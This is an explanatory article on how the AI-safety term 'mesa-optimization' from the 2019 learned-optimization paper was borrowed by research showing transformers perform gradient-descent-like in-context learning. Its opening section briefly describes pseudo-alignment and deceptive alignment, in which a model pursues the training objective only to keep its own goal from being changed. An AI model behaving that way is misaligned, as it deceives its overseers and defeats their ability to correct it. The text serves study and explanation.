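# "Mesa-optimization" in research on in-context learning: how the term was borrowed and what it came to mean

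## What did "mesa-optimization" mean in 2019, and what is in-context learning?

Mesa-optimization is a term from AI safety research for when training a machine learning model produces a model that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), chiefly because such a model might pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Machine learning researchers later used the term for something that looks much less dangerous. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) applies it to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, that fits a small model to the part of a sequence it has read and uses that model to predict what comes next. When the small model is linear, this is a form of regression. Whether the two uses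 of the term describe the same thing depends on what the 2019 definitions require.

### Optimizers, base and mesa

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters. To train one, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and run an algorithm that changes the weights so as to bring the loss down. That algorithm is usually some version of gradient descent. It works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

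$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a model with a single weight predicts $y$ as $w \cdot x$, and its only training example is $x = 2$ and $y = 6$. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals $\frac{1}{2}(2w - 6)^2$. At $w = 0$, the model predicts 0, the loss is 18 and the gradient is −12. One step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves the weight to 1.2 and the prediction to 2.4, and the loss falls to 6.48. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a language model repeats this process with billions of weights and a huge amount of text.

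Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The space may consist of outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". Learning algorithms such as gradient descent qualify because they search through possible weights, and planning algorithms because they search through possible plans. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it does not qualify because it runs no algorithm; its designer did the searching. Image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, although training has optimized them to make few errors.

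So the test concerns a system's internal workings, and good behavior alone is not enough to pass it. Hubinger explained this choice in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast hosted by Daniel Filan. Two models may act identically throughout training, one because it searches for ways to reach an objective and the other because it follows rules of thumb, and then act very differently in a new situation. To predict which of them training will produce, researchers have to consider what the model looks like inside. The 2019 paper concedes that it would be hard to establish that a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and researchers have only a limited view of what happens inside a network. People can therefore disagree about how much counts as search.

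The paper's toy example illustrates the remaining terms. An agent learns to find its way to doors in mazes, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red.

| Term | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | The training process that searches for a good model | The algorithm that adjusts the agent's weights |
| Base objective | The criterion by which the base optimizer selects | 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise |
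| Mesa-optimizer | A trained model that is itself an optimizer | The agent, if it searches for routes that score well |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion by which the mesa-optimizer selects | Perhaps doors, perhaps anything red |
| Outer alignment | Matching the base objective to what the programmers want | Making sure that doors are the right thing to reward |
| Inner alignment | Matching the mesa-objective to the base objective | Making sure that the agent seeks doors |

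In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that seeks doors will go to a blue door, while an agent that seeks red things will navigate just as skilfully to a red object, even though its record in training was perfect. Hubinger and colleagues call the agent that seeks red things pseudo-aligned. It is more worrying than an agent that merely gets lost, because it keeps its abilities in the new maze but uses them to pursue the wrong objective.

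A mesa-optimizer in this vocabulary is the whole trained network. The paper warns against picturing a smaller agent that has sprung up inside it.

The prefix marks an optimizer's level relative to the base optimizer. A meta-optimizer sits one level above the base optimizer and has the task of producing or tuning it, as when one learning system adjusts the settings of another. A mesa-optimizer sits one level below. Hubinger and colleagues translate "meta" as Greek for above and "mesa" as Greek for below, and credit the pairing to an article by Joe Cheal. These translations are questionable. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a commenter called sam 4 objected that the words are closer to "after" and "within". An older name for much the same idea was "optimization daemon", which Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace because it made the optimizer sound like a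 person. The paper ends with a glossary because, as Hubinger told AXRP, others might come to use the terms differently, and readers should be able to look up what the paper had meant by them.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer evolution as an analogy, though they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Evolution, as a base optimizer, selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced human brains, which search for ways to reach their own goals. Those goals are not genetic fitness, and people who decide against having children do poorly by that measure.

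### Two separate questions

The paper asks when learned algorithms will be optimizers. It separately asks what objective such an optimizer will have and how developers could align it. A mesa-optimizer whose objective agrees with the base objective everywhere is still a mesa-optimizer, and the paper calls this case robust alignment. Proving that a network is a mesa-optimizer in the full 2019 sense therefore does not show whether its objective differs from the base objective.

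On when optimizers will appear, the paper has only theoretical considerations to offer. Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training has no reason to build a search procedure for it. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the strongest programs of the time searched through possible moves while they played, using a procedure that programmers had written in by hand. The general idea is that search pays when situations vary a great deal, and Hubinger and colleagues put it into a small formula. Suppose that an environment comes in $N$ variants, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has a budget $P$ of "optimization power", measured in bits, where one bit cuts the set of candidates in half. It can spend $f(x)$ of this budget on building a model that does $x$ bits of optimizing for itself each time it runs, and it has to spread the rest over the $N$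 variants. The best choice is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Each extra bit of $x$ helps in full on every variant, while the resources it uses come from a total shared among all of them. As $N$ grows, the resources taken from each variant shrink towards zero, and a model that does its own optimizing becomes the better choice. The paper says that this toy model rests on questionable assumptions. Still, the case it describes is close to that of a network that meets a new task in every sequence it reads, and the term later appeared in research on such networks.

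Several objectives can fit the training data equally well, as redness and doors did. The extreme case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a model has worked out the base objective and pursues it during training only so that training won't change the model's own objective. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they called their own work speculative.

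### Meta-learning, the nearest case in 2019

They did name one line of research as coming close. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, usually involves a slow process that works across many tasks and tunes a fast one, which adapts to each new task. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version by Hochreiter and colleagues from 2001. It used a recurrent network, which takes its input step by step and carries an internal state forward. At each step the network received a number $x$ and the correct $y$ for the previous step, and had to output the new $y$, the value of a function at $x$. Every training episode used a different function from the same family. After enough episodes, the network could get better at a new function within the episode even with its weights held constant.

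After training has fixed its weights, a network can still learn through its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes afresh from each input. In the recurrent network, these activations hold a record of what the network has seen so far in the episode. If training has set the weights suitably, the step from one set of activations to the next can implement a learning algorithm.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In one experiment, the network chose repeatedly between two options that gave rewards with unknown probabilities. Training ran for 20,000 episodes of 100 choices, with new probabilities in each episode. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for this problem, but worse than Gittins indices, the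 optimal method. When they removed the reward input, the network performed at chance, so it must have been learning from the rewards as they came in. Wang and colleagues concluded that the network had acquired a second learning procedure, separate from the one that trained it.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss this work, together with a similar system by Duan and colleagues, and judge that such research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers", which stops short of calling these networks mesa-optimizers. The paper is less cautious elsewhere. It describes the approach as meta-learning that attempts to use mesa-optimization, and a footnote treats it as demonstrated that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. Later uses of the word for networks that learn within a single input were therefore close to the paper's own usage.

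The 2016 evidence, however, concerned only behavior. Beating UCB shows that a network learns well from its rewards, but not that it performs a search or represents an objective internally, both of which the 2019 definition requires.

### Transformers and in-context learning

Most work on learning within a single input has since moved from recurrent networks to transformers, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A text transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

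The layers that matter most here are those for self-attention, which let the vector at one position draw on the vectors at others. From each token's vector the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. For the token at position $t$, as *Transformers in Vision* (2021) sets out, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the keys, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share:

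$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s} \, v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r)}$$

The standard version also divides the scores by a constant. The sum stops at $t$ because a model trained to predict the next token must not use later tokens. The weights that produce queries, keys and values are fixed after training, but the shares depend on the input text. An example early in a prompt can affect the answer at its end through these shares.

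*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) made this effect famous with GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token of text. Given a prompt with the lines "cheese: fromage", "bread: pain" and "apple:", such a model might continue with "pomme", though nobody has told it to translate into French and none of its weights has changed. The paper calls this few-shot learning when the prompt contains several demonstrations (typically 10 to 100 in its tests), one-shot when it contains one, and zero-shot when it contains only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. In-context learning is the general name for such improvement from data in the input, with the weights unchanged.

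Brown and colleagues define in-context learning as the inner loop of meta-learning. The inner loop runs within the forward pass on each sequence, while the outer loop is training, in which gradient descent changes the weights. Unlike in the earlier experiments, nobody arranged the training data as a series of tasks. Ordinary text sometimes contains repeated small tasks, and the model develops its ability to learn in context by training on them.

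The model may learn something new from the prompt, or it may only recognize which of its existing skills the prompt calls for. GPT-3's training data included plenty of French, so the two word pairs may only have shown it which skill to use. Brown and colleagues meant their term to cover both possibilities. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, describing in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from training. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues wrote that the mechanisms behind in-context learning were "still largely unknown".

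The two loops map easily onto the 2019 terms, with the outer loop as base optimizer and the inner loop as mesa-optimizer, and *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) labels them this way. But "inner loop" refers to any adaptation in the forward pass. If that adaptation is just recognizing a familiar task, it is hard to see what the network would be optimizing. The inner loop counts as a mesa-optimizer only if it runs an algorithm with an objective. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that the forward pass does run such an algorithm, namely gradient descent on a loss built from the examples in the prompt.

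## What did the 2022 papers show, and how did the word enter them?

In 2022, three research groups trained transformers on regression problems to study how the models learn within a prompt, and a fourth applied a similar idea to existing language models. Ordinary text is a poor test of this learning because nobody knows exactly what a model should learn from a given prompt. For linear regression, statisticians know the best possible answer and several ways to compute it, so researchers can compare a transformer's predictions with the results of each method.

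### Transformers trained on regression

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set up the task that the other two groups adapted. Each prompt is built from a random linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $x$ and $w$ are lists of 20 numbers. The transformer receives example inputs with their values, then a new input, and must output the function's value for that input. They trained a small network, with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, for 500,000 steps. Each step used 64 new prompts, so training covered 32 million different functions.

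The benchmark was least squares, which picks the $w$ that minimizes the sum of squared errors on the examples. Without noise, 20 examples are enough to determine 20 unknown numbers, so the error of least squares drops to zero. The transformer's error was 0.02 at that point and 0.0006 after 40 examples, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Memorized functions can't explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million functions from training would have left an error of about 0.2. In another run, Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 functions, and the error stayed about as low, although the best match among those would have left an error of about 0.5.

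The network did not behave exactly like least squares. When the researchers tripled the size of the inputs, its error after 40 examples rose to 0.58, while least squares would still have made no error. The network could also learn other kinds of function. On small decision trees, its error after 100 examples was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used method. Garg and colleagues concluded that the network encodes a learning algorithm, but they did not identify the algorithm or establish how far large language models do anything similar.

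Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, took up the question of which algorithm it is. Their hypothesis was that the network's activations encode a smaller model, here the list $w$, and that the network updates this model as it reads more examples. They first proved that suitable transformer weights exist for two algorithms. One is gradient descent. The other is ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their values in $y$, its solution is

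$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), least squares gives $w = 2$, and a penalty of $\lambda = 5$ pulls it down to 1.

Training may not find the weights used in such a proof, so Akyürek and colleagues also trained transformers, on inputs of eight numbers, and compared their predictions with those of known algorithms. Their main model, with 16 layers, matched least squares to within a squared error of 0.01 for almost any number of examples, and matched a single step of gradient descent much less closely. With fewer than eight examples, many functions fit perfectly, and the model's predictions matched the one with the smallest weights, which is what least squares conventionally returns. When the examples contained noise, the predictions followed ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty for that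 amount of noise. Among smaller models, those with a single layer came closest to one gradient step, though not very close, while those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression.

These comparisons concern only outputs, so the researchers also trained probes, simple models that predict a given quantity from a network's activations. In a network for inputs of four numbers, the probes could recover $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares $w$ from around layer 12, the order in which the formula uses them. Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones, so the network stored these quantities differently from the constructions in the proofs. Akyürek and colleagues called this evidence preliminary.

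### One attention layer as one gradient step

The construction of Akyürek and colleagues needs several layers for one step of gradient descent. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, which Johannes von Oswald and colleagues at ETH Zürich and Google Research first released in December 2022, gives a construction that needs just one attention layer. This made it practical to check whether training finds the construction.

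The derivation starts from a linear model $y = Wx$ and $N$ pairs of inputs and targets. The loss is half the average squared error:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

One step of gradient descent from the initial weights $W_0$ changes them by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top$$

so each pair contributes its error multiplied by its input.

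A transformer can't change its own weights during a forward pass, but it can change the vectors at each position. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore rewrite the step as a change to the data. The error on pair $i$ after the step is

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\, x_i - y_i \;=\; W_0 x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$$

Changing the weights and keeping the target fixed (left) gives the same loss as keeping the weights fixed and moving the target by $\Delta W x_i$ (right).

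An attention layer can make this change to the targets if it has no softmax. Such a layer, called linear self-attention, multiplies each value by the plain dot product of key and query and adds the results to the vector already at that position:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \,(k_i \cdot q_j)$$

Here $P$ is one more matrix of trained weights. Suppose that every token $e_j$ holds a whole pair, with $x_j$ in its upper part and $y_j$ in its lower part. The construction then chooses the weights so that

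$$k_i = \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad q_j = \begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_i = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ W_0 x_i - y_i \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

Keys and queries copy the input, and the value is the model's current error. Putting these into the attention formula leaves the upper part of each token alone and changes the lower part to

$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)(x_i \cdot x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

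which is exactly the moved target. The token for the query has no known target, so its lower part starts at $-W_0 x$ and ends at $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x$. Flipping the sign gives the prediction of the updated model. The paper states this equivalence as its Proposition 1.

For an example with single numbers, take the context pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), an initial weight of 0, a learning rate of 0.4 and the query 3. Gradient descent computes the change in the weight as $-0.2 \times \big((-2) \times 1 + (-4) \times 2\big) = 2$, where 0.2 is the learning rate divided by the number of pairs. The new weight is 2, and the prediction for the query is $2 \times 3 = 6$. The attention layer does the following:

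| Context pair | Value (error at weight 0) | Key times query | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | −4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | −24 |

The products add up to −30, and $P$ scales this sum by 0.2 to give −6. The query's lower entry moves from 0 to −6, and the sign flip turns it into the same prediction of 6. Both methods multiply the same numbers, but in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the errors and inputs into a new weight and then applies it to the query, while the attention layer multiplies each input by the query before adding anything up. Working in this order, the layer never computes the new weight of 2 or the loss.

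One step solved this regression only because the learning rate suited the data. If the context pairs are (1, 2) and (1, 2), the best weight is still 2, but the same step moves the weight only to $0.2 \times (2 + 2) = 0.8$, and the prediction for the query is 2.4. A learning rate of 1 would have been right for these pairs, but the layer's rate is part of its trained weights and is the same for every prompt. More layers help because each can take another step. With the same rate of 0.4, a second layer raises the prediction to 3.84 and a third to about 4.7.

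### What training found

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer from random initial weights. Each prompt had 10 noiseless context pairs from a new random linear function, and each input was a list of 10 numbers between −1 and 1. They compared the trained layer with one whose weights they had set by hand according to Proposition 1, using a learning rate tuned on 10,000 tasks. Across five random seeds, the two layers had the same loss. On 10,000 new tasks, their predictions were almost identical and changed with the query in almost the same way.

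The researchers also compared the weights of the trained and hand-built layers. Doubling one matrix and halving another can leave a layer's output unchanged, so they corrected for such differences before averaging the two sets of weights. The averaged layer had the same loss as both originals. This is stronger evidence that the two layers work the same way than matching predictions, since averaging two networks that work differently usually gives one that works badly. Both layers' errors also rose quickly on inputs larger than those in training. When the researchers applied each layer 50 times in a row, with a damping factor on its updates, the loss fell at the same pace for both.

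The case is convincing for this one layer, but the result is less surprising than it sounds. Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that a gradient step is the best a single layer of this kind can do on the task. If so, successful training could hardly have found anything else.

Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The paper explains this with a variant called GD++, which also changes the inputs at each step:

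$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j$$

Here, $X$ has the context inputs as its columns, and $\gamma$ is another number to tune. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others, because a learning rate small enough for the steep directions is too small for the flat ones. The change to the inputs evens out the curvature. The conference version of the paper reports that, across 10,000 tasks with 25 pairs per prompt, the steepest curvature was about 80 times the flattest. With the $\gamma$ that the researchers found in a trained network, their formula reduces this ratio to about 16.

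GD++ almost perfectly described a network that applied the same layer twice, and averaging the weights worked there too. For a network with five different layers, the researchers had to tune a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each step, 10 numbers in all, to get a close match. Averaging the weights of this network increased the loss. Its predictions still looked like those of a gradient method, but its weights no longer provided direct evidence that it used one.

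Akyürek and colleagues found that the predictions of deep transformers matched least squares more closely than they matched a single gradient step, which is compatible with these results. On a linear problem, gradient descent that starts from zero and runs for long enough ends at the least-squares solution with the smallest weights. Once a network's predictions match that solution, we can't tell from them whether the network used many gradient steps or some other method.

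The paper also examines some of the ways real transformers differ from these models. With softmax restored, a single attention head could not match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because the second can subtract most of the distortion that softmax introduces in the first. Proposition 1 also needs an input and its target in one token, whereas ordinary sequences put them in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer can copy them into one. A two-layer network trained on separate tokens performed as well as one gradient step rather than two, which fits the idea that its first layer did the copying. For curved functions such as sine waves, the researchers put a small nonlinear network before the attention layer, which then performed a gradient step on the transformed inputs.

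The paper's general hypothesis is that in-context learning in transformers trained to predict sequences is gradient-based optimization of a loss built from the context. This goes well beyond the experiments, which the authors noted were limited to small transformers and simple regression problems without noise. They expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". A footnote jokes that an overconfident transformer came up with the title. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* extended the claim in 2023 to models that predict each next element of a sequence.

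### Language models as "meta-optimizers"

Also in December 2022, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a similar argument about language models that others had already trained on text. They begin with a linear layer that has received a gradient update from training inputs $x'_i$. The update is a sum of error signals $e_i$ multiplied by those inputs, so the layer's output for a new input $x$ is

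$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i \,(x'_i \cdot x)$$

The sum on the right has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values and the old inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues start from attention and work back to the weight update. If one ignores the softmax, attention to the demonstrations in a prompt has the same effect as a change to the layer's weights. They call the values "meta-gradients" and the language model that produces them a "meta-optimizer".

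This proves less than Proposition 1. Any linear attention layer can be written in this form, whatever its weights are, because any values can be treated as the error signals. To be gradient descent, the update must also follow the gradient of some loss. In Proposition 1 it does, since the values are the errors of a specific model on the context pairs. Dai and colleagues give no such loss for their meta-gradients.

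Their case therefore rests more on experiments. They tested two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets. For each dataset, they put up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned the model, training it a little further on the same demonstrations by real gradient descent. Fine-tuning went through the demonstrations once and changed only the weights for keys and values. Each model got some questions wrong without demonstrations but right after fine-tuning. With in-context learning, the smaller model got 86% of those questions right and the larger one 89%. The two methods changed the attention outputs in related directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one. Random changes scored about 0, and identical directions would score 1.

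The overlap in correct answers is weak evidence on SST2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences. With demonstrations in its prompt, the smaller model got 92% of those questions right, but it got 93% of all questions right, so general accuracy accounts for the overlap. On SST5, which has five labels, the figures were 67% and 45%, so general accuracy doesn't account for all of it. The accuracies also differ a lot. On SST2, fine-tuning by gradient descent raised the smaller model's score only from 70.5% to 73.9%, while in-context learning raised it to 92.7%. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that standard attention with softmax may be more complicated than their analysis, and that they had tested only classification.

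Dai and colleagues call GPT a "meta-optimizer", which differs from "mesa-optimizer" by one letter. In the 2019 vocabulary, however, a meta-optimizer is one level above the base optimizer, and a mesa-optimizer is one level below it. GPT is the result of training, so if it is an optimizer at all, it is a mesa-optimizer. Dai and colleagues do not cite Hubinger and colleagues, and presumably took their prefix from meta-learning.

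### From older names to "mesa-optimization"

Researchers had several names for learning within a forward pass before they began calling it "mesa-optimization". Garg and colleagues called their method an instance of "meta-learning" or "learning-to-learn", and Akyürek and colleagues wrote of inner and outer learning procedures. These terms remained in use. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), a theoretical paper that uses Garg and colleagues' framework, describes the approach as "learning a learning algorithm" from data.

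"Fast weights" is a more specific name, which Jürgen Schmidhuber used in a 1992 paper. It refers to weights that a network sets for itself while it processes an input, as opposed to the slow weights that training adjusts. In the worked example, multiplying the values by the keys before the query arrives gives $0.2 \times \big((-2) \times 1 + (-4) \times 2\big) = -2$. This is the updated weight with its sign reversed, and it exists only for that prompt. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber had already pointed out in 2021 that linear self-attention works this way, and von Oswald and colleagues built their construction on that work.

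The word "mesa-optimization" had appeared in research on in-context learning earlier in 2022, as a safety concern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) mentions worries that mesa-optimization might be the mechanism behind in-context learning, and describes it as a hypothesized situation in which models develop an internal optimization algorithm. The paper found that, at least in small models, the main mechanism is something simpler called an induction head. This is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. The researchers reported no evidence of mesa-optimizers.

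The December 2022 version of *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* presents its result as a link between transformers and meta-learning. It also discusses induction heads at some length, but its main text doesn't use the word "mesa-optimization", and its references don't include Hubinger and colleagues. The version for ICML 2023, a machine learning conference, added the word and describes mesa-optimization as an "emergent optimizer within a learned neural network". The first version already contained the construction and the main experiments, so the new name did not depend on any new finding about objectives.

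The phrase is close to the 2019 definition, but it leaves out the reason for coining the term, which was that the learned objective might differ from the base objective. The ICML paper does not discuss such a mismatch. Its inner loss is the squared error on the context pairs and its base objective is the squared error on the query, so a network that does well on the first will usually do well on the second.

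## How was the claim extended to next-token prediction in 2023?

The 2022 regression experiments gave transformers prompts made up of examples followed by a question, but language models train on running text, in which examples and questions aren't marked. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, first released in September 2023 by a team again led by Johannes von Oswald, investigated whether a similar algorithm appears when a transformer simply learns to predict the next element of a sequence.

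### From regression prompts to sequences

The main experiments used sequences of states, each a list of numbers, instead of text. A linear rule generated each sequence by multiplying the current state by a hidden matrix $W^*$ to get the next one. The researchers drew a new random $W^*$ for every sequence, so a network could not memorize the rule and had to infer it from the states it had already read. They chose orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a state without changing its magnitude, so the states would not shrink toward zero or grow without limit.

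Training minimized the squared error of the prediction at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert s_{t+1} - f_t(s_{1:t}, \theta) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the transformer's weights, $T$ for the sequence length and $f_t$ for the prediction after $t$ states. This setup is closer to language modeling than regression prompts are, but it is still quite far from it, because language models choose from a fixed vocabulary and use a different loss.

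In a regression prompt, each item is either an input or a target, but in a sequence, a state can be both. The fifth state is the target when the network predicts from the fourth, and then the input for predicting the sixth. Once the sixth state arrives, the fifth and sixth together give the network another example of the rule. The network makes a prediction at every position in a single forward pass, each time with one more state to learn from. The researchers measured in-context learning by how the error changed as this context grew.

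### The hypothesis

They proposed that training produces a transformer that carries out four steps in its forward pass. First, it represents a linear model with parameters $W$, which the researchers called mesa-parameters. Second, it builds a loss from the states it has read so far:

$$L_t(W) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{i+1} - W s_i \rVert^2$$

This loss is the mesa-objective. Third, the network minimizes it, and fourth, the network applies the resulting $W$ to the current state $s_t$ to predict the next state.

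For the sequence 1, 2, 4, which is simpler than any in the experiments, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(2 - W)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(4 - 2W)^2$. It is smallest at $W = 2$, so the prediction is $2 \times 4 = 8$. The loss uses the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), as in the earlier worked example of an attention layer, but here the network has to find the pairs itself.

The two levels differ in what changes and when:

| | Base level | Mesa level |
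|---|---|---|
| What changes | The transformer's weights $\theta$ | The mesa-parameters $W$ |
| Data | All training sequences | The current sequence up to position $t$ |
| When | During training | During one forward pass |
| What remains afterwards | A trained network | A prediction of the next state |

The hypothesis does not require the network to store $W$ anywhere. The researchers described the steps as implicit, as they are in the 2022 construction.

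### Token binding

To build the loss, a network must combine each state with the one before it, a step called token binding. The 2022 networks had to do much the same when an input and its target came in separate tokens.

In their simpler experiments, the researchers did the binding themselves. They gave the network tokens of the form $e_t = (0, s_t, s_{t-1})$, with an empty slot for the prediction. Suppose that a linear attention layer takes its keys from the previous states, its values from the states that followed them, and its query from the current state. It can then write this into the empty slot:

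$$\eta \sum_{i=2}^{t} s_i \,(s_{i-1} \cdot s_t)$$

That is the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent on $L_t$, starting from $W = 0$ with learning rate $\eta$. For the sequence 1, 2, 4 and a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction is $0.2 \times (2 \times 4 + 4 \times 8) = 8$.

A standard transformer receives raw states, so it must learn to do the binding. The researchers expected its first attention layer to copy each state into the token after it, much as the first part of an induction head does. Copying the previous state is enough for these sequences because each state depends only on the one before it.

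### Gradient steps and preconditioning

A single gradient step is rarely enough. In a regression prompt, later layers can take more steps by updating the error on every example. This is harder in next-token prediction, because a mask stops each position from using later ones. The token at position 5 can update its error only with a model fitted to the first five states, and the token at position 20 with a model fitted to the first twenty. After one layer, each position in effect has its own $W$, so a second layer that adds up their errors no longer takes an exact second step on $L_t$.

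The researchers therefore worked out another method, which changes the input to the linear model. With a small penalty on large weights, the exact least-squares prediction is

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_{i+1} s_i^\top\Big)\Big(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + \frac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1} s_t$$

where $S_{t-1}$ has the states up to $s_{t-1}$ as its columns, and a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty. The first factor is the weight matrix that one gradient step from zero produces with a learning rate of 1. The remaining factors are the current state after a correction for the curvature of the loss. If a network has already computed this corrected state, one gradient step completes the solution. Such a correction is an example of preconditioning, and GD++ in the 2022 paper used the same idea.

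The correction involves inverting a matrix, which a linear attention layer cannot do in one go, but a stack of layers can approach the result gradually. Let $A$ be the matrix to invert and $x$ the current estimate of the corrected state. Each layer can make the update

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,(s_t - A x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Most of the work lies in multiplying $x$ by $S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top$. This gives the sum of $s_i (s_i \cdot x)$ over the earlier states, which is what linear attention computes when its keys and values are the same. Each position adjusts only its own estimate and reads the earlier states in their original form, so the mask does no harm.

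For the sequence 1, 2, 4 without a penalty, $A$ is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, and the corrected state is $4/5 = 0.8$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting value of zero, the first four estimates are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. The final gradient step multiplies the estimate by $2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2 = 10$, so stopping after one, two, three or four updates gives a prediction of 4, 6, 7 or 7.5, compared with the exact answer of 8.

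Ordinary gradient descent on $W$, with a learning rate of 0.1, produces the same four predictions. The two methods arrange the calculation differently, but in this basic form their outputs are identical, so researchers have to look at a network's intermediate computations to find out which one it uses.

### Networks that received ready-made pairs

The clearest evidence comes from a single linear attention layer with two heads, which the researchers trained on tokens that already held each state and its predecessor. The error of one step of gradient descent with a tuned learning rate closely matched the layer's error at every context length. The match became essentially perfect when the researchers gave the formula its own initial weights $W_0$ instead of starting from zero. The trained weight matrices showed the pattern of the construction, with some noise. As in 2022, the researchers averaged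 the trained weights with the constructed ones to check that the two layers worked in the same way.

So a trained layer can carry out one gradient step even when nobody poses a regression problem during training. But the researchers had supplied the pairs, which they expected to steer training towards this solution. The step also solved the task poorly. Its error did not fall steadily as the sequence got longer, and a layer the researchers had designed to solve the least-squares problem exactly did far better.

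A fixed learning rate helps to explain the problem. In the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the correct $W$ is −1, and every pair contributes −1 to the sum in the gradient step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step gives $W = -0.5$ after five pairs, −1 after ten and −2 after twenty, so the prediction improves up to the tenth pair and then gets worse.

For deeper networks, the researchers used tokens with four slots, $(0, s_t, s_t, s_{t-1})$. The second copy of the current state lets a network correct one copy and keep the other intact. After training a linear transformer with six attention layers, they noticed a clear structure in its weight matrices and used it to write a formula for the network with 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200. The formula matched the trained network's performance, and performance barely dropped when they averaged the two sets of weights.

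The short formula is strong evidence that the network does something simple, but weaker evidence of what it does. The researchers found the formula, which can combine gradient steps, preconditioning and mixtures of the two, hard to interpret as a mesa-optimization algorithm.

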